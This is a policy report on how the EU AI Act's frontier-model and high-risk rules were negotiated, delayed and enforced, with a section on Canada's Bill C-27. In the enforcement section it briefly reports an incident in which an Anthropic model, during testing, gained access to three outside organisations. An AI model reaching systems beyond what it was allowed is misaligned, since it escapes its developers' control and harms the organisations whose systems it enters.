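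Gebru and colleagues argued that some harms, such as hate speech against minorities and the release of memorised medical documents, come from the model and occur no matter how a customer adapts it. They argued that rules on uses alone would therefore put the whole burden on companies that lack the means to fix the problem, while the developer profits from those companies' products. For the same reason, they called the Council's exception for developers that disclaim high-risk uses a "dangerous loophole".

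The researchers got part of what they wanted. Developers of general-purpose models now owe information to the firms that build on them, and cannot avoid this duty with a disclaimer about high-risk uses. But the brief, which AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* summarises, also called for a definition much broader than chatbots and language models. It would have covered, for example, statistical models that a hospital could adapt to predict health risks or a government could adapt to allocate welfare benefits. The final definition probably leaves out many such models because it requires a model to perform many distinct tasks.

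*FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, which also published the pause letter, likewise recommends that the Act's definition of general-purpose systems, and its rules for them, include foundation models and generative AI. The institute and present-harm researchers disagreed about which dangers mattered most, but both asked legislators to regulate model developers. This is evidence against the idea that attention to models displaced the present-harm researchers' agenda, which included regulating models.

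### The order of bargaining

Negotiators had largely drafted the core duties for high-risk systems before the quarrel over foundation models. A Council of the EU note of 25 September 2023 lists Articles 8 to 12 among those ready for political confirmation. They include the rules on risk management, data, documentation and record-keeping. Officials left some passages open until politicians had settled larger questions, among them foundation models, bans and police exceptions. The remaining steps were:

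- 2–3 October: The third trilogue endorsed some of the less controversial parts. It failed to agree on which systems count as high-risk or on the law's scope.
- 24 October: The fourth trilogue settled the classification of high-risk systems and gave general guidance on foundation models.
- 24 November: The presidency circulated its proposals on law enforcement to member states. Those on foundation models followed on 28 November.
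- 6–7 December: The fifth trilogue opened with a 22-hour session, in which negotiators provisionally settled foundation models.
- 8 December: Negotiators spent the last day on bans, police biometrics and national security, and reached a deal late that evening.

Foundation models could most plausibly have hurt the policing file by taking up negotiating time. The presidency's Council of the EU note of 17 October shows that it planned to discuss both subjects on 24 October. But according to *EU on cusp of agreement on AI Act* (2023), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the meeting included no substantial discussion of bans or law enforcement. Foundation models then took up much of November, and by the time negotiators concentrated on the police exceptions, they had been in session for a full day and night. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that some of his sources were too exhausted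 to remember details agreed twelve hours earlier.

However, negotiators often leave the most sensitive subjects until the end, and member states would have fought over police powers whenever the law was negotiated. Governments had not neglected the subject either. IAPP's *European Council presidency circulates AI Act compromise text for law enforcement* (2023) records that the presidency sent member states its policing text before its text on models. Lack of time may have made the police provisions less precise, but there is no sign that it changed what each side wanted.

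### Was anything traded?

The clearest documented trade took place within the policing file, where concessions on some police and border uses were exchanged for concessions on others. In October the presidency proposed what it called a package. Parliament would give up some of the bans it wanted, those uses would be classed as high-risk instead, and the EU might add monitoring and oversight. The Council of the EU note then went through individual items. For instance, member states could accept Parliament's addition of systems that identify people at the border to the high-risk list, while Parliament would drop its addition of systems that forecast migration.

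The same note links the two issues once, in a way that would have helped people. The presidency suggested that the AI Office, a new body to supervise foundation models, could also help examine complaints about biometrics and receive regular reports on how police used live identification.

A text the Council presented during the December session, published in Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, shows governments pushing hard on policing. In October the presidency had suggested letting police use live identification to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, down from 32 in the Commission's proposal. The December text listed 19, including computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods. This is consistent with governments wanting something in return for accepting duties on models, but it could equally be an opening position in a final round of negotiations. The clauses on bans and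 police uses contain no concession on foundation models in either direction.

Parliament's negotiators disagreed about how to respond to the Council's demands. Dragoș Tudorache, the liberal negotiator, supported them at least for a time, according to Henning. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Henning attributes her support to her party's interest in a successful Spanish presidency, a motive unrelated to general-purpose AI. Brando Benifei, the chief Social Democratic negotiator, opposed the demands, and Parliament's team eventually agreed on counter-demands with more bans.

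One account, Bertuzzi's article for the think tank CEPA, does describe the deal as an exchange. He lists new transparency duties for models such as GPT-4 alongside bans on most facial recognition and some predictive policing. "In return", he writes, Parliament accepted an exemption for military AI and allowed police to use biometric identification in some cases. The wording implies that Parliament made these concessions in exchange for the duties and the bans together. It does not show that the duties alone required any concession, and a journalist summarising a 36-hour negotiation may have meant only that each side won some points.

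A hidden trade remains possible, based on research into how other EU laws are negotiated. For *The Corridors of Power in Brussels*, Egendal (2025) interviewed politicians, diplomats and officials about trilogues in general, and in 30 of 62 interviews they described trading issues as an important tool. The issues in a package need not be logically connected. Negotiators also follow the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so either side could have reopened the provisional deal on foundation models on 8 December. Egendal doubts that anyone takes official minutes of these meetings.

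It is therefore unknown whether Parliament accepted police exceptions to protect the model duties, or whether France and Germany relaxed their opposition on models because they were winning concessions on policing. Testimony from several negotiators, or the successive drafts of 6–8 December, could settle the question. The only evidence of a trade so far is one ambiguous phrase in a news analysis, and the written proposals suggest otherwise because they offered concessions on other issues.

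### Why governments prevailed on policing

Palmiotto's *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (2025) examines how protection of fundamental rights rose and fell during the Act's legislative process. She used process tracing, a method that follows a decision through its stages to identify what caused the outcome. In the 2024 working paper that preceded the article, Palmiotto found that the trilogues were decisive. Parliament succeeded in adding safeguards for fundamental rights overall, but the Council had the most influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes this to member states' reluctance to give the EU authority over matters they regard as central to national sovereignty.

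If she is right, governments would have resisted Parliament's bans even if ChatGPT had never appeared. The dates support her. According to EDRi, France secured the Council's exemption for national security during its presidency in the first half of 2022. The Council's position of December 2022 already included broader police exceptions than the Commission had proposed. General-purpose AI was also on the Council's agenda by then, but the dispute that nearly defeated the Act came a year later.

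Parliament's clearest gain was the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires some deployers of high-risk systems to examine the effect on people's rights before use. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Political agreement on AI Act* describes it as one of Parliament's major additions to the proposal. Parliament also won a ban on systems that use biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as race, political opinion or religion. It lost on emotion recognition, which the Act prohibits in workplaces and schools but not in policing or migration control. The digital rights group Access Now blames this outcome on pressure from member states in *What’s not in the EU AI Act deal*.

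On live biometric identification, the final law is much weaker than Parliament's June 2023 position, which had no exceptions. But the Commission's 2021 proposal contained similar exceptions, as Mason Hayes & Curran notes, and already required prior authorisation. Agence Europe reported that the deal added an assessment of the risk to fundamental rights. Parliament therefore failed to keep its improvement on the proposal, but people did not lose a protection the proposal had given them. People did lose some protection on national security. According to the Council's summary of the deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the law should not affect member states' powers in this area or those of any body they entrust with such tasks. Bertuzzi considered this exclusion broader than the equivalent provision in the EU treaties.

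### The filter for high-risk systems

For someone applying for a job or a loan, the filter matters more than the police exceptions. The Commission's 2021 proposal classed every system on its list of sensitive uses as high-risk. A Council of the EU paper from September 2023 compares the later positions of the Council and the Parliament, and shows that both had already decided to leave some listed systems out of the high-risk category.

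The Council's version exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause significant risk. Parliament's version treated a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A company claiming that its listed system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object. Companies that misclassified a system and sold it before the three months were up would have faced fines.

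Under the compromise, listed systems are high-risk by default, but the company assesses for itself whether its system qualifies for an exception. The company must document the assessment, register the system in a database and accept spot checks. Parliament, which had defended rights more strongly on policing, asked for criteria that would give companies more flexibility.

The final Act grants the exception to systems that carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles individuals always remains high-risk. A developer of hiring software who interprets these categories broadly can therefore sell a tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, and an authority may discover the mistake only after people have used it on applicants.

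This weakened protections compared with 2021, and the prior review by an authority that Parliament wanted would have been a stronger check than self-assessment. But the frontier rules probably did not cause it. Parliament and the Council both wanted a filter before the fight over foundation models, and they settled it on 24 October, before France, Germany and Italy issued their paper. In the same talks, the presidency also proposed dropping the Council's exemption for small companies that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, which would protect more people.

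### The verdicts of 2024

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May. Civil society groups criticised it. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, concluded that the Act fails to protect the rule of law and civic space effectively and puts industry, security services and police first. It said the Act sets high technical standards for developers, but that its measures for fundamental rights are full of exceptions.

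In *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act*, Fair Trials objected that the Act's ban covers some predictions about individuals but still lets police use software that predicts where crime will happen, despite evidence that such software reinforces racism. The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung (2025) also question, in their chapter *The European Union’s AI Act*, whether the law will meaningfully protect the people whom AI affects.

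The critics mostly blame governments and industry for weakened protections. EDRi wrote that if the Council rejected the Act, it would be because governments had put the AI industry and national law enforcement ahead of human rights. During the talks, Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* listed the regulation of foundation models alongside policing and migration among the vital issues still open. ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a letter from civil society groups, asked governments for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. These groups wanted stronger rules on both foundation models and present harms. Later amendments postponed the high-risk duties before they had applied, and EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) describes those amendments as a further weakening.

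## Why do the EU's general-purpose rules apply while its high-risk rules were postponed?

The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and moved them to December 2027. The high-risk rules depended on technical standards and national authorities that were not ready, and companies pressed hard for more time. Work on general-purpose models may have slowed some of the guidance, but there is little sign that it caused the postponement.

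### The two timetables

The law firm Cooley compared the old and new dates:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | August 2026 | Unchanged |
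| High-risk duties, listed uses | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Several present-harm rules started on time, and the bans started before the general-purpose duties. The transparency rules on chatbots and deepfakes protect people from deception. A voluntary code on AI-generated content helped companies comply with them, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that more than 180 organisations have signed it. The EU postponed the rules that relied on official standards and on a network of national inspectors and certifiers.

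The general-purpose rules are also being phased in. The Commission could not fine anyone under them for the first year, and developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Late standards and late guidelines

The AI Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms. For example, it requires training data to be sufficiently representative but does not define how representative is enough. Technical standards turn such phrases into procedures that a company can follow, and a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply. The EU asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. They missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to Andrews's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. That was months after the duties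 were due to start.

The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, saying it was still working through months of feedback. It released a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Some governments had also struggled to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives all three delays as reasons for the new dates, and adds that keeping the old dates would have risked a significant increase in costs.

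The general-purpose rules needed less preparation than the high-risk rules. The Commission alone enforces them, and nobody has to certify a model before its release. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which fills in the details much as standards would, and the AI Office organised the work. The code was also late, published on 10 July 2025 instead of by the Act's deadline of 2 May, but the Commission still let the duties begin on schedule about three weeks later.

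The high-risk duties could legally have started on time despite the late guidance, because the Act does not require companies to follow a standard. But thousands of companies would then have had to work out their own tests, and legislators decided against that.

### From the November proposal to the May deal

Duball reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year halt to the high-risk rules, largely because guidance and standards were missing. Their open letter of July 2025 also asked for a two-year halt to the general-purpose duties, which were due to apply a month later. The Commission refused that summer. By November it had changed its mind on the high-risk rules, but by then the general-purpose duties were already in force. Andrews notes that members of Parliament questioned how much large technology companies had influenced the change, which followed months of pressure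 from the US government for lighter regulation.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. Duties for listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission declared that support adequate, and duties for products after twelve months, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council removed the link to standards and support and made the two deadlines the fixed start dates.

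The Commission made this proposal more than two months before its guidelines were due, so missing the February deadline cannot have prompted it. Duball considers the late guidelines a main reason legislators then hurried the law through. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the AI Act as an adviser to Brando Benifei, told Andrews that the Commission seemed to be concentrating on the Omnibus rather than on what the Act already required of it. If she is right, work on the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, competed most directly with work on the high-risk guidelines.

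By the time of the second trilogue, on 28 April 2026, negotiators no longer disagreed about the length of the delay. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026) lists five open subjects:

- the ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material
- the treatment of AI in products that already have their own safety laws
- the division of supervision between the AI Office and national authorities
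- the extra time for labelling AI-generated content
- the deadline for national "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under supervision

The talks collapsed over which laws should apply to products such as machinery and medical devices. Parliament's centre-right, backed by Germany, wanted these products to follow their own sector laws instead of the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI, but his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, urged their colleagues in the European Parliament to resist the change. Almost every government in the Council opposed moving whole sectors out of the Act, so the presidency offered six narrower concessions, which were not enough for Parliament.

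Two days later the presidency asked governments which further concession they could accept. One option was to move only machinery, and the 7 May deal did so. Machinery makers will follow the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028.

Negotiators made a documented trade, but only within the high-risk rules. The duties on model developers were not on the list of open subjects, so there is no sign that anyone accepted a delay to the high-risk rules to protect those duties. Lobbying is a simpler explanation. High-risk duties fall on many European manufacturers and employers, whose governments spoke for them, while the duties on the most capable models mostly affect a few American companies. This is an inference from who lobbied, and no negotiator has confirmed it.

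### Did general-purpose work take staff from high-risk guidance?

Work on the general-purpose rules could have delayed the high-risk rules because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and also drafts the high-risk guidelines (Interoperable Europe, *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act*, 2026). In late 2024 and the first half of 2025, when it should have been preparing those guidelines, it was also organising the Code of Practice. Published figures for its total staff come from different people and do not all count the same thing. The earliest is in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), an article by the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss. Later figures appeared in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* and in a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members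 of European Commission’s AI Office*.

| When | Whole office | Relevant teams | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on implementing the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Safety unit still without a head | Transformer |
| Before August 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| August 2026 | Not given | 71 in the compliance and safety units together | Politis |

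If the last two rows describe the same units, about 30 people worked on regulation and compliance, fewer than worked on the safety of advanced models. That is a small team for the guidance it had to produce. The European Commission listed about a dozen sets of guidelines still to come, on subjects from incident reporting to the fundamental rights impact assessment, so months spent on the Code of Practice could well have delayed the guidelines on high-risk systems.

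However, none of the figures show how staff divided their time, and no public record of that has been found so far. Moving people between the teams might not have helped much, because most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, while guidelines on which recruitment tools count as high-risk need lawyers and employment specialists. The AI Office also had little control over the two other causes of the delay, since CEN and CENELEC write the standards and national governments appoint the national authorities. A staff shortage could explain why the guidelines were three months late, but it does not adequately explain a sixteen-month postponement that the Commission justified mainly by the lack of standards.

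The Omnibus could worsen the competition for staff, because it gives the AI Office more to supervise. The Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for areas such as policing, border control, courts and finance. A national authority would still supervise the German hiring tool described earlier, because the software company built it on someone else's model. If the model's developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, and an emergency involving the model could draw staff away from complaints by job applicants.

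The Commission estimated that its new tasks, including an EU-level sandbox, would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of them filled by moving existing staff. The remaining 38 match the number of people that Fortune (2026) reported the AI Office was adding as enforcement began. If these are the same posts, much of the recruitment that accompanied the start of the frontier rules was planned for supervising AI systems, including high-risk ones. Politis reports that the new posts will be spread over the compliance unit and the unit for advanced models, so some may end up on frontier work.

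### What the Omnibus added

The Omnibus also strengthened protection against one kind of present harm. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Record's *European leaders unveil tentative deal for AI Act simplification* reports that legislators took up the ban on intimate images after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had published millions of sexualised images of people without their consent.

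The ban applies to a developer if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly generate it with the system and the developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can therefore break the law even if the chatbot was not designed to generate such material. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system in order to generate it. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaches of the general-purpose duties.

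The second addition concerns testing AI systems for bias. Someone checking whether a hiring tool ranks people of a certain ethnicity lower needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as a specially protected category. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose. The Omnibus extends the permission to deployers and to other systems and models, where strictly necessary and with safeguards such as deletion afterwards. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and could shut some groups out.

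However, the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the provision creates no duty to look for bias. For listed uses such as recruitment, the duty to check training data for bias does not start until December 2027. Until then, a retailer can leave its hiring tool untested, though the provision gives it a clearer legal basis for testing.

### EDRi's case that it is a rollback

In a joint paper published in June 2026 with Amnesty International, Access Now and six other organisations, EDRi called on Parliament to reject the Omnibus. Its most serious objection is that the delay can exempt some systems permanently. High-risk duties do not apply to systems on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly, so a later date lets more systems in without safeguards and gives companies a reason to launch early. Under the EU text, the exemption covers each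 type and model, so a company that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones afterwards without new duties. Hiring software changes often, so many tools may not stay exempt for long, depending on how strictly authorities interpret a significant change. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

EDRi also criticised the treatment of companies that decide for themselves that a listed system is not high-risk. The Commission had proposed that these companies no longer have to register such systems in a public database. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but reduced the information companies must enter. According to EDRi, a public entry no longer has to give the company's reasons for exempting itself or the countries where it sells the system. This will make it harder to check whether companies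 are abusing the exemption. An industry group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, complained that registration was still required at all.

EDRi argued that sector law on machinery deals with physical safety and was never meant to catch bias or worker monitoring. It warned that the new permission to use sensitive data for bias testing will make such use routine in AI development, including for systems that escape most of the Act's requirements. It accepted that the image ban addresses a severe harm, but considered the wording too broad and the process too hurried.

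In its proposal, the Commission described the changes as technical and expected no effect on fundamental rights, because they left the Act's scope and the requirements for high-risk systems as they were. It also saw no policy options worth comparing in an impact assessment. The high-risk requirements do survive, and a later start may improve compliance by companies that need standards in order to comply. But the argument is weaker for someone who applies for a job in 2027, because a requirement that has not started does not protect them. The argument is also out of date, because the final law narrows the definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI in a product is high-risk, and takes machinery out of most of the Act.

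EDRi's complaint about whom the Commission listened to has some support. According to the Future of Life Institute, 35 organisations and researchers pointed out in spring 2026 that the Advisory Forum, the Act's formal channel for civil society, still did not exist seven months after applications closed. Critics could respond to the Commission's open call for evidence, which drew 513 responses, but they lacked the standing body that the Act had promised them. In its paper, EDRi blames the rollback on industry, the German government and the Commission's deregulation agenda, not on the general-purpose rules.

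### The AI Liability Directive

The EU also abandoned a proposal that would have helped people claim compensation when AI harmed them through a company's fault. Under the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases the court could also have presumed that the company's fault led to the harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. This would have mattered to rejected job applicants, who usually cannot see how a hiring tool works. The Commission used discrimination in recruitment as an example.

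In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its work programme, saying it foresaw no agreement and would consider whether to propose something else. It formally withdrew the proposal later that year. Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in Parliament, objected. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination.

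The Commission did not mention general-purpose models in its reason. Legislators had largely set the directive aside until they finished the AI Act, so the long negotiation over that law, including the dispute over foundation models, delayed the directive. Governments' lack of interest in the directive is a more direct cause, and it lasted after the AI Act was complete.

### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

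The clearest case of present harms losing priority to catastrophic ones occurred within the general-purpose rules. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show compliance. Transformer reported that 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed by mid-September 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk, and the experts who wrote it had to decide which risks those developers must always assess.

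The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, manipulation, and the use of models to automate AI research. In the third draft, from March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks that developers could choose to consider. Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Virkkunen that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary.

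The final code names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

When developers look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, fundamental rights are still among the broad types of risk they must consider. They therefore have to consider discrimination, but they can decide whether their model's discrimination is serious enough to count, a choice they don't have with the four named risks.

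The legal argument for the change is that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while even a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants. But the definition also covers fundamental rights, so the code weakened a link between frontier rules and present harms that legislators had created in 2023. This is a small case of crowding out, since people who wanted protection from discrimination lost one source of it while assessing catastrophic risks stayed mandatory. Their main protection, the high-risk duties, did not depend on the code.

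### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has mainly asked questions in its first months of enforcement. The news site Forkast reports that the first formal requests for information went out on 29 August, to more than 30 developers. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that on 14 October Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. None of these subjects is discrimination itself, although monitoring could reveal discriminatory uses.

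The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI hacked Hugging Face and, during testing, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

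The outcome may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers internal testing, which would put these incidents outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that a failure to assess risk during internal research could still count as a breach. In November 2025, after companies said they needed guidance on this exemption, the Commission promised to prioritize it, though the examples it gave came from medicine.

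Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told members of Parliament that the Commission can fine a company it finds in breach and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

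## What happened in Canada and South Korea, where one bill carried both kinds of rule?

The EU passed both kinds of rule in one law and later postponed one of them. Canada's government added AI rules to a privacy bill, and the whole bill died in January 2025. The AI rules probably delayed the privacy reform by a few months, but a dispute over who would enforce privacy law did more to stop it. South Korea passed a combined law in December 2024, and both kinds of rule took effect on the same day, though the government suspended the fines.

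### Three laws in Bill C-27

Canada's privacy law for companies took effect in 2001. The government introduced a replacement, Bill C-11, in 2020, but it lapsed with the 2021 election (DLA Piper, *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again*, 2025). The government tried again with Bill C-27 in June 2022. According to the law firm Gowling WLG (2025), the bill combined three separate initiatives: a new consumer privacy act, a tribunal to hear privacy appeals and impose fines, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

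As introduced, AIDA was a present-harm bill. It covered "high-impact" systems and aimed to prevent harm and biased output, a concept the government drew from the Canadian Human Rights Act. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In a June 2023 debate recorded in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214*, Rick Perkins, a Conservative member of Parliament, complained that the minister would define the term, set the rules and fine those who broke them.

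On 28 November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee studying the bill his proposed amendments to AIDA. They defined a system as high-impact if its intended use fell into one of seven classes:

- decisions about employment, including recruitment and pay
- decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and with what priority
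- biometric identification without consent, and the assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which another law covered
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

The same letter proposed duties for general-purpose systems, which AIDA had not covered separately. Before releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, take measures against it, test those measures, and have a third party check its compliance. It would also have had to make best efforts to ensure people could recognise AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Whoever ran the system afterwards would have had to monitor it and report serious incidents.

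These duties only partly resembled frontier rules. The letter justified them by risks to society as a whole, such as disinformation, but it set no compute threshold, so they would have applied to modest general-purpose systems too. They also covered biased output. A general-purpose system intended for hiring would have had to meet both sets of duties. The November package added to AIDA's protections by explicitly covering job applicants for the first time.

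### Did the AI part delay the privacy reform?

The House of Commons sent the bill to its industry committee in April 2023, and the committee began its study in September. By 29 May 2024 it had held 31 meetings and heard 93 witnesses, according to Gowling WLG's timeline. The proposed tribunal came up in 60% of meetings and harm from AI in 65%, so the AI part used time that the committee could have spent on privacy.

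The time it used is harder to estimate. The committee had agreed to wait for the AI amendments until its hearings on AI began, which suggests that those hearings filled much of the period from late November 2023 to 14 February 2024, when testimony ended. That period was less than three months, including the winter recess, of the twenty months the bill spent with the committee.

The committee then began going through the bill clause by clause in April 2024. The privacy act was in clause 2 and AIDA was in clause 39. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party (NDP) said there were more than 240 proposed amendments, but the committee had considered only 11 when it paused at the end of May. It was still on clause 2 on 26 September, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 136* (2024).

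Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, told the committee that it had reached an impasse over the tribunal, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Conservatives wanted to give the tribunal's powers to the Privacy Commissioner, the independent official who investigates breaches of privacy law, and the NDP also feared that political appointees would overrule him. The committee spent much of that meeting on motions about a green technology fund and electric vehicles. Masse doubted that Parliament could still get to the AI part of the bill, but he thought the privacy work was worth saving.

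No AI provision caused that impasse, and the committee never reached the AI clauses. By November 2024, however, the parties were divided on both the tribunal and AIDA, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), and the committee had postponed the bill until at least February. If the committee had settled the tribunal dispute, AIDA might have been the next obstacle.

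### The attempts to split the bill

AIDA could also have delayed the privacy act in another way, by preventing it from moving ahead alone. Masse said he had asked the minister to separate the two in 2022. Opposition members then proposed it in the House at least four times:

| When | Proposed by | Division of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Conservatives | Privacy, tribunal and AI in three bills |
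| November 2023 | Conservatives | AI in a bill of its own |
| Spring 2024 | Conservatives | Privacy in one bill, tribunal and AI in another |
| December 2024 | NDP | Privacy and tribunal in one bill, AI in another |

In June 2023 Perkins said the government had "bolted on" the AI part to what was essentially a rewrite of Bill C-11. This was five months before the minister proposed the general-purpose duties, so those duties cannot explain the first attempt to split the bill. The second attempt came two days after the minister's letter and a year to the day after ChatGPT's release. In that debate, reproduced in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #259* (2023), the Conservative Michelle Rempel Garner compared AIDA to rules for scribes put forward after the printing press had already spread. She moved to adjourn the debate in order to bring the split itself to a vote, but the House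 defeated her motion.

General-purpose AI affected the bill mainly because ChatGPT made AIDA look out of date. The new duties the minister proposed were partly a response to that criticism. They were one of five groups of AI amendments, and even without them the opposition would still have complained about vague definitions and a lack of consultation.

By spring 2024 the proposed division had changed and would have separated the privacy act from both disputed parts, as openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #314* shows. The NDP's version in December would have left the tribunal attached to the privacy act, so the deadlock would probably have continued in the new bill. Masse said that the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, civil liberties groups and a legal clinic for internet policy supported separation, and that the Privacy Commissioner also saw benefits in it. In April, more than twenty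 organisations, including Amnesty International's Canadian section, had asked the government to redraft AIDA after proper consultation.

The government refused to split the bill. Kevin Lamoureux, who spoke for the government in the House, warned that splitting it "could ultimately prevent one aspect from being able to pass", according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386* (2024). This is the usual argument for bundling, and the government was presumably thinking of AIDA, which had less support. Time for the debate ran out that afternoon.

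On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament would be prorogued, which ended the session and killed every unfinished bill. Commentators disagreed about why Bill C-27 had not passed by then. Gowling WLG reported a widespread feeling that bundling the privacy reform with AIDA had held it back. In IAPP's *Bill C-27 awaits fate after Canada's prime minister resigns*, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, favoured dropping AIDA from any new version to speed up the privacy reform, while another commentator blamed parties that had stalled in committee to deny the government a win.

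The evidence suggests that AIDA somewhat hurt the privacy act's chances. It took up hearing time, gave the opposition a reason to attack the bill, and tied the privacy act to a part that few members wanted to pass as written. But Bill C-11, which had no AI act attached, also failed, and the tribunal alone was enough to stop the committee in 2024.

### What has replaced Bill C-27

Fasken (2025), another law firm, predicted after the prorogation that the bill would not return in the same form because AIDA was controversial, despite broad agreement on the need for privacy reform. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-36, a new privacy act without AIDA. It was the Liberals' third attempt at privacy reform (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week*).

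The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, as opposition members demanded in the debates on C-27. It also includes rights concerning automated decisions, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), so it would keep some protection for people whom companies assess by algorithm. Parliament Audit puts the maximum fine at $25 million or 5% of global revenue. The Privacy Commissioner would not enforce the law, which could revive the dispute over the tribunal. The law professor Michael Geist does not expect the law to take effect until about 2030.

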